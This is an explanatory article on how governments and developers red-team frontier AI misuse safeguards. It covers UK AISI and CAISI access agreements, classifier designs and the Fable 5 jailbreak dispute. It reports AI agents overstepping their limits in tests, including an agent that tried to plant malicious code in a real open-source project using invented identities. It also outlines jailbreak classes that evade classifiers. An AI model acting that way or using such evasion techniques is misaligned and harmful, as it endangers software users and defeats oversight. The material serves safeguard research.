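# Red-teaming the misuse safeguards of frontier AI models, and where it meets adversarial robustness research

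## What safeguard red-teaming is and which governments do it

Safeguard red-teaming is trying to defeat an AI model's misuse safeguards, as an attacker would, to measure and improve them. Misuse safeguards are technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from an AI system. The practice centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and on the help they could give someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. The name comes from military exercises, in which a "red team" plays the enemy.

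Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind red-team their own safeguards. Governments also red-team these safeguards, chiefly through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither body can compel a developer to hand over a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements with the companies. In September 2026, a White House request put British access to new American models in doubt for several weeks.

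### Capability and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model could do for an attacker, while a safeguard evaluation measures whether the attacker can get the model to do it. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A test of how well Mythos can hack therefore also applies to Fable, but it does not show whether a criminal with an ordinary Fable account could use that skill.

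A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. In its *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the model's overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any it had released. It also reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity way around Fable 5.1's safeguards. The safeguard finding is harder to rely on. Completing a hacking task shows that a model has the capability, but failing to find a way past the safeguards may only mean that the testers stopped too early.

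Government capability tests often run with the safeguards switched off, so they don't measure how well those safeguards prevent misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models on a cyber range, a mock network for practising attacks. The designers had modelled the range on a defended company network and hadn't planted a way in. Both Astra models solved it. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and they cautioned that the results do not reflect what the public versions would do.

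Safeguard red-teaming and capability evaluation overlap in practice. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published before it changed its name in 2025, lists breaking safeguards among the institute's early methods for finding out what a model can do, since a refusal may hide an ability. Testers don't need to break the safeguards if the developer gives them a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training.

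UK AISI also tests what models do when nobody has asked them to misbehave. For the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers gave the model an ordinary cyber evaluation inside a simulation and counted the attacks it launched outside its instructions. It launched them more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Such tests look for wrongdoing by the model itself, whereas safeguard red-teaming assumes a human wrongdoer who wants the model's help. The same protective layer may still matter in both cases. The testers had turned off the model's cyber classifiers because these would have blocked some of the activity they wanted to count.

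### Jailbreaks, classifiers and robustness

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow and work for only a few requests, while a universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. The distinction matters because a serious attacker, such as someone trying to make a weapon, usually needs help at many stages. With narrow jailbreaks, they would have to find a new one for each stage. A universal jailbreak avoids that work, and whoever finds it can share it with people who could not have found it themselves.

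One common safeguard is the misuse classifier, a separate AI model or a probe on the main model's internal activity that flags or blocks harmful requests and answers. The main model has also learned to refuse some requests, so an attacker may have to fool both. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests too. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cyber skills, and accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless or borderline work. They produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable cyber model. A developer could prevent all jailbreaks by making a model refuse everything, so a claim about a safeguard's strength means little without some account of how much legitimate use it blocks.

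Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning system keeps working as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers first studied it in spam filters and image recognition, where a small, deliberate change to a picture could make a system mislabel it. Ordinary accuracy is an average over the inputs that happen to arrive, whereas robustness depends on the worst input an adversary can find. For example, a classifier that catches 999 of 1,000 harmful requests in a fixed test set is very accurate on that set, but it isn't robust if the request it missed points to a trick that works on the other 999. Safeguard red-teaming measures the adversarial robustness of a particular product, often under a release deadline, with the developer waiting to fix what the testers find.

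### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up its institute in 2023, after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when it was renamed the AI Security Institute. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Bloomberg ranks it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

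The AI Security Institute tests more than safeguards. *Early lessons* listed four areas of testing: misuse, with a focus on chemical, biological and cyber harm; effects on individuals and society; the ability of AI systems to act autonomously; and the strength of safeguards. The institute's case for government testing was that an outside tester has no commercial stake in the result and can check a company's claims about its own product, while a state tester can also draw on secret information about who might attack and how. But it judged the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

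The same essay contains a pilot scheme for fitting tests to short deadlines:

- Tier 1 consists of automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Tier 2 adds manual work, including new attack strategies, and takes one to two weeks.
- Tier 3 brings in full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps human volunteers, and can take several weeks.

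A surprising or worrying result at one level triggers testing at the next. The scheme dates from the institute's early period, but it shows why the length of access matters. A team that gets a model ten days before release can run the automated tests and perhaps some of the manual ones, but it may not have time for the deepest search for jailbreaks.

By mid-2026 the institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to an opinion article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank. Its author credits the institute with finding more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5's protections against biological misuse, all of which OpenAI fixed before release. The author openly admires the institute and argues that London is the best place for independent reviews of this kind, but concedes that the institute has no power to impose decisions on companies or governments.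 It can press a developer to fix a flaw, but the developer decides whether to fix it and when to launch.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The law firm DWT (2026) says that Biden-era officials modelled CAISI's testing programme on safety institutes abroad, and that the programme focuses on national security risks from cyber, biological and chemical misuse. By the time *Early lessons* appeared, the British and American institutes had signed a memorandum of understanding and begun joint testing.

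The American institute announced its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* ties the new terms to instructions from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan.

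The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release. They also support testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. This total isn't directly comparable with that of its British counterpart, which counts models, because a single model may go through several evaluations.

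NIST says the agreements are meant to support voluntary product improvements and give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and where international competition stands. It adds that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Both points suggest that measuring capabilities is a major aim of the programme. CAISI's role is also partly diplomatic, because the administration has made it the industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI.

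### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order is about defending American computer networks. Section 3, which covers testing, gave officials 60 days to build two things.

A classified process measures the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a separate voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government and developer may choose together. Trump ruled out reading the section as creating a "mandatory governmental licensing,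 preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The testing in section 3 covers only cyber capabilities. The section sets no standard for safeguards and does not mention biological or chemical misuse. The Treasury and the security departments lead, while NIST has a consulting role through its director. DWT thought the new process might still build on CAISI's evaluations, because so much of the government's expertise is there.

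The 30-day window was a compromise. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press's comparison of the two texts. Companies had reportedly worried that a wait that long would delay their products or keep them from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety testing (The Washington Times, 2026). The shorter window eased that worry but didn't remove it, because the window still comes before release to other partners. If officials treat a foreign testing body as one of those partners, it can't get the model until the window ends.

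### The withholding of models from British testers

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit the model to UK AISI for testing before release, although American organisations had received access. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first Anthropic pre-release evaluation to go ahead without the institute. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, the news raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI.

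Both sides were conciliatory in public. Britain's Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until US officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the account to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official justified the request by saying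 that the developers were American companies, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

The reports also covered models other than Mythos. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted. The evidence against OpenAI is weaker. It shows that the White House made a request, but not that OpenAI complied for any particular model, and UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

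The official's explanation also doesn't address UK AISI's access to the earlier Mythos 5. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, pointed out that UK AISI got to test that model even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected American organisations after a US government review. (In June the US had also temporarily barred foreign users from the model under export controls.) A rule that the US reviews models first could fit this history if the US finished early enough for UK AISI to test the model before launch. But the policy the official described is broader than the June order, whose voluntary window applies only to models that pass the cyber threshold.

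An incident from the summer may also have contributed to the decision on Mythos 5.1. When UK AISI ran cyber tests on several models, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to win over its maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring. Any connection to the Mythos 5.1 decision is a guess, because nobody involved has publicly linked the pause to it.

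Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had worked with early versions of its safeguards and that their findings had led it to change its defences. Testers who first see a model after launch can still find flaws, but Ticong observes that by then it is too late for the developer to repair the safeguards before anyone relies on them.

The US government withdrew its request within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without defying the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that pre-release testing would continue, and was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. According to Stan's report of the interview, when asked whether the arrangement would last,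 Narayan replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

British access had resumed at least in part by early December. UK AISI's results, published on 1 December, include a recent OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in a configuration that ordinary customers cannot get. OpenAI is therefore cooperating, but the results don't establish whether the testers had the model before its release. Anthropic's position is less certain, and it is unclear whether British testers saw Mythos 5.2 before the company released it on 9 November. The agreements remain voluntary, as they were in August, and October's reversal depends on a political understanding that either government could revisit.

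### The steps of a safeguard test

A test begins with a statement of which attackers the safeguards must withstand, what skill and resources those attackers have, and what kind of help they ask for. The developer then gives the testers access, and they attack the safeguards, report what worked, and attack again once the developer has made repairs. The testers and the developer use the results to estimate how much effort a successful attack still takes, and the developer decides whether that is enough for release. When a flaw is found, before or after release, someone has to rate how serious it is, report it privately to the developer, and decide how much to publish and when.

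## The safeguards under test and what they must withstand

Developers of frontier models use several safeguards against misuse. They train the model to refuse some requests and use other software to check prompts and replies. They may also review conversations later, and they offer some versions of the model only to customers they have vetted. Each safeguard relies on different information, so each misses different attacks.

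### The layers of a deployed system

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, divides misuse safeguards into three groups. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep dangerous people from using it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as attacks change. The scheme leaves out security against model theft, although a thief could run a stolen copy without the developer's classifiers.

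The innermost system safeguard is refusal training. The model can consider the whole conversation when deciding whether to refuse, but it is also what the attacker is trying to manipulate. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection refusal training gave on its own by replaying a sample of prompts that human red-teamers had written for an earlier test. A helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a model with refusal training to about 14%. Adding a classifier on inputs cut the rate to 2%, and classifiers on both inputs and outputs cut it to 0.5%. The helpful-only model's rate was low, probably because many red-teamers had changed the questions so much that even an unprotected model no longer gave the dangerous answer. In a separate test using only jailbreaks that worked on a helpful-only model, 86% also worked against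 refusal training.

Other safeguards can hide a weakness in refusal training. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's model with different safeguards switched off. An early variant without its biological classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. Testing only the production system would have missed the problem and left the product relying on its classifiers alone for these requests. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test.

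An input classifier checks the prompt before the model starts to answer, so it can block an openly dangerous question but cannot take the answer into account. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway, but if it has no access to the question, it may miss a disguised answer. A probe uses the main model's internal activations, which a separate classifier never receives, and it adds very little computation because the main model has already produced them.

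All these checks are weak against someone who splits a dangerous project into many harmless-looking requests and spreads them over several conversations. Developers therefore also look for patterns after the fact. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Such monitoring can connect requests that a real-time classifier treats separately, but the attacker may already have the answer by the time anyone notices.

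A developer that detects misuse can ban the account, but the person behind it may open another. Identity checks make returning harder and provide evidence of who is asking and why, which the text of a request lacks. Anthropic runs such checks on organisations that apply for Mythos. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that business customers outside the verification programme for cybersecurity can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. That route restricts what the model can be used for more than who can use it. Vetting does not reveal what an approved customer will do later, or whether someone has stolen the customer's login.

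A safeguard can pass a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system sent it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. This fallback is more useful to an honest customer than a refusal, but it also gives an attacker a second model to target. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, noted that every successful break in Anthropic's attack evaluations of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Testers therefore need to know in advance whether a harmful answer from the weaker model counts as a failure.

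### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic described the design of its classifiers in two papers, published in January 2025 and January 2026. The design starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. The rules on chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry but restrict acquiring restricted chemicals. The permitted categories matter as much as the restricted ones, because a classifier trained only on dangerous examples would tend to block harmless chemistry too.

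Developers have few real examples of people seeking help with weapons, so Sharma and colleagues generated their training data. A helpful-only model wrote questions covering every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team removed accidental refusals and multiplied the remaining examples by translating and rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak methods. They also had a model generate new attacks, and added harmless material from contractors to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules, generate new data and retrain.

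The classifiers themselves are language models that the team fine-tuned, meaning that it gave them further training for one task. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and judges whether to block it. The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)

where t₁ to tₖ are the tokens so far and y = 1 means that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Training penalises errors at every position, which pushes the classifier to recognise a dangerous answer early. As training goes on, the score at each position gradually changes from the estimate for that position to the highest estimate so far. This matches how the system works in use, since one high score is enough to end the answer.

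The paper's main results come from two different systems. Human red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team then built a more usable version from a smaller model, with rules that covered only chemical weapons. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model. With its classifiers, the system blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them, but human red-teamers had not attacked it. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The experiments therefore did not show that one system could withstand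 thousands of hours of human attack while refusing less than 1% of ordinary traffic.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* two classes of attack that had got past the older design. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request through harmless material, so the input classifier may not recognise it. Obfuscation attacks disguise the answer so that it may make sense only to someone who has seen the question. Both exploited the separation between the classifiers, since the output classifier could not see the prompt.

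When the team tried two of these attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards may therefore still give poor advice, but the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's abilities less.

The team changed the design in three stages:

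- An exchange classifier replaced the separate input and output classifiers. It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to deceive but cost about 50% more to run.
- A two-stage cascade reduced the cost. A small classifier screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier could afford many false alarms, because an alarm led to a closer check instead of a refusal.
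- The final production system replaced the small classifier with a probe. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combined the two scores.

The probe is simple enough to write out. At token k it calculates

zₖ = w · ψₖ + b

where ψₖ is a long list of numbers describing the main model's internal activity at that point, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A higher z means a higher estimated probability of harm. For a request that the probe sends on, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

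The training labels applied to whole exchanges, but many harmful exchanges begin innocently, so a simple training method would teach the probe to flag innocent openings. The team gave more weight to the positions that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word would not trigger a flag.

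The probe needs much less computation because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. The mistakes of the probe and the separate classifier were also less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which helps to explain why combining the probe with a classifier improved robustness.

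The researchers compared four systems on cost and refusals:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and red-teamers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in it than in the other three systems. The improvement in refusals is less clear. The paper compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the production system.

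The team measured a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, by running the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals may be lower. The 2025 classifiers refused chemistry questions more often than ordinary ones, and the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A working chemist could therefore meet far more refusals than the overall rate suggests.

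### OpenAI's monitoring stack

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a fast first-tier classifier to decide when to run one that needs more compute. The first tier sends content to the second classifier if it is about a high-harm subject such as biology, whereas the first stage of Anthropic's cascade looks directly for jailbreak attempts and harmful exchanges.

A topic filter has an easier task because it doesn't need to separate a vaccine researcher from someone making a weapon. The second tier can do that. But every ordinary biology question then goes on to the second tier, which takes more compute. An attacker who disguises the subject may avoid the second tier altogether, so testers would want to attack the topic filter separately.

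OpenAI ties the strength of its safeguards to ratings of what a model can do. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) treated that product as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which activated the safeguards for that level. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gave Astra the company's first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards for release. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

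OpenAI's other layers resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes defence in depth, a combination of model alignment, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes trust-based access among the safeguards for a life-science research model. A classifier cannot settle every case from the text alone, so both companies rely partly on knowing the customer.

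### Turning a usage policy into a requirement

A list of safeguards doesn't tell testers what result would be good enough. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers work through five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve.
2. Set out which safeguards the deployed system will use.
3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Outside organisations should produce some of this evidence or review it.
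4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was adequate at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

The institute also suggests showing the final justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version of it, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

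Its example for the first step begins with a typical usage-policy sentence, "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks". This is a rule for users, which a developer could enforce by banning people after they break it. The institute turns it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. It adds that developers should name the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they are making.

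The revised sentence still leaves a tester guessing about what counts as an attack and how hard to try. A fuller version might read:

The safeguards must prevent an attacker from getting the model to write a working exploit for a software flaw that has no public exploit. The attacker is a competent programmer with no professional hacking experience who works alone for up to a month. They can read all published jailbreak research and open a new account after a ban, but they have no verified access and no copy of the model.

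Testers are looking for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. A general explanation of computer security would not count. The red team should have the same skill and time as the attacker described in the requirement. A success by ten specialists over six months would be worth knowing about, but it would not show that the safeguards had failed this requirement. The attacker is assumed to be able to open new accounts, so testers can't treat a ban as the end of an attack. The last clause excludes theft and misuse by approved customers, which need requirements of their own.

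The word "prevent" is also too absolute. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them require enough time and resources that they can be detected before anyone uses them at scale. A realistic requirement therefore needs a limit, such as a minimum amount of effort for attackers or a maximum level of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by the AI Security Institute and outside researchers, takes the second approach. Its hypothetical developer must show that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a threshold chosen in advance. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that such thresholds let a developer base release decisions openly on test results.

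The attackers a developer plans for can change the whole design of its safeguards. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with non-experts whom a model might raise to expert level. Anthropic's classifiers at that time blocked a narrow range of questions related to biological weapons. By the launch of Fable 5, the company was also worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky biological research. These groups can present a dangerous task as ordinary science, so blocking openly weapons-related questions would do little to stop them. Anthropic responded by blocking most biology and chemistry requests.

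### Dual-use requests and the safety margin

Many requests are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help a defender or an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines likewise have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from.

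After Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic published four categories of cybersecurity use and a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
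| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing existing malware | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

Even the prohibited category includes activities that defenders carry out regularly, such as testing whether data can be taken out of a network. Anthropic prohibits them because they help attackers much more than they help defenders. In the high-risk dual-use category, legitimate and criminal requests may look identical. A penetration tester with a client's permission to break into its systems would ask the model the same questions as a criminal attacking those systems, and a classifier cannot verify that permission.

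The line between high-risk and low-risk work also depends on what other models can do. If only Fable 5 can find a type of flaw, Anthropic wants to block the search. Once other widely available models can find it, the company sees more benefit in letting defenders use Fable 5 for the same task. Whether a request should be blocked can therefore change even if the request and the model stay the same. The difficulty of finding a flaw is also hard to judge in advance, because a user who asks the model to check code may not know whether the code contains an obvious mistake or one that only a top expert would find.

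Anthropic handles this uncertainty with a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so only those that look clearly safe get through. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the margin much larger for this model than for any earlier one. The margin also helps against minor jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary may reach only low-risk material that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution.

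That protection makes the model less useful to legitimate users, who far outnumber attackers. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a wider margin blocks an extra 1% of legitimate requests. In every million requests, the developer would block about 10,000 more legitimate ones in the hope of catching some of the 100 malicious ones. That may be reasonable if one successful attack could kill many people, but it is harder to defend when attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

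Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers covered much more ground. The effect on some users was severe. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and used the question "What is protein?" as an example. As paddo pointed out, Fable 5.1 also scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The cyber safeguards accounted for the gap, even though the tasks were not about cybersecurity.

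A developer can block fewer harmless requests by moving the classifier's threshold, which also lets more harmful requests through, or by training a classifier that better separates the two. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its classifier for biology after consulting experts and rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. Biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% in its tests, which mostly benefited students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

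Fable 5.2 continued the trend in November. Pogorelec reported that in early testing it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The fall in blocks neither confirms nor refutes this, because it could come from more accurate detection of misuse or from a narrower safety margin. Testers would have to attack both versions under the same requirement to tell which.

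### When nobody has agreed what counts as failure

A vague requirement may cause no trouble until someone finds a flaw in the safeguard. In the 2025 bug bounty for Constitutional Classifiers, participants submitted nine reports with substantial answers to more than six of the ten dangerous questions, but no report had substantial answers to all ten. The safeguard clearly failed if the requirement was to "block harmful answers", but it passed if the requirement was to stop any single technique from getting answers to every question.

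The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 began after Amazon researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and the model stayed offline for more than two weeks.

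Anthropic argued that the technique had got only as far as the safety margin. In its own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. The safeguards had met their requirement if it was to keep attackers from gaining abilities they could not get elsewhere.

Other reasonable requirements lead to a different verdict. If the classifiers had to block everything inside their intended boundary, including the margin, the Amazon technique defeated them. If they had to block exploit writing, they failed in the single demonstration, regardless of what other models could do. Anthropic published its detailed categories only after the model's return, so the company and the government had no detailed public standard to consult when the report arrived. Those categories list exploit development as high-risk dual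 use, and vulnerability finding as high-risk or low-risk depending on what other models can find.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That overall judgement doesn't show which of these requirements the old safeguards had met. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The change also made Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so fixing a flaw that the company considered minor inconvenienced legitimate users.

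## Running a test from access to repair

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how government testers had attacked their safeguards and what the companies had fixed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers UK AISI's red-teaming of safeguards against biological misuse and a security test by CAISI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of attacks by both institutes on Anthropic's classifiers.

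Both accounts come from the companies whose products the testers attacked, and the governments published little of their own. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the companies shared non-public tools and safeguard details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements. Both statements refer readers to the company posts for the findings, so the companies chose which flaws to describe and how to present the repairs. OpenAI's system cards fill some of the gaps and include a few less flattering details.

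### Access that attackers do not have

A tester with an ordinary account learns only whether the system answered. Testing this way is realistic but slow, because a refusal doesn't show which safeguard caused it or how close the attack came to working. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government testers several kinds of extra access.

The first access was to prototype safeguards not yet in a product. Testing a prototype leaves the developer time to change the design, but attackers will face a different system. For example, UK AISI's early work for OpenAI used an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards. The testers and OpenAI then had to check which attacks also worked on the new product.

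Both companies also supplied helpful-only models. Anthropic provided a range, from unprotected models to ones with every safeguard running. A tester can develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it as the developer switches on each layer. If the attack stops working when the output classifier is switched on, the tester knows to work on getting past that classifier. Testers can also compare a jailbroken model's harmful answers with the unprotected model's to tell whether the jailbreak has made the advice worse. Outsiders have no unprotected version, so they have to attack all the layers at once and may not know whether a poor answer is due to the jailbreak or the model's own limits.

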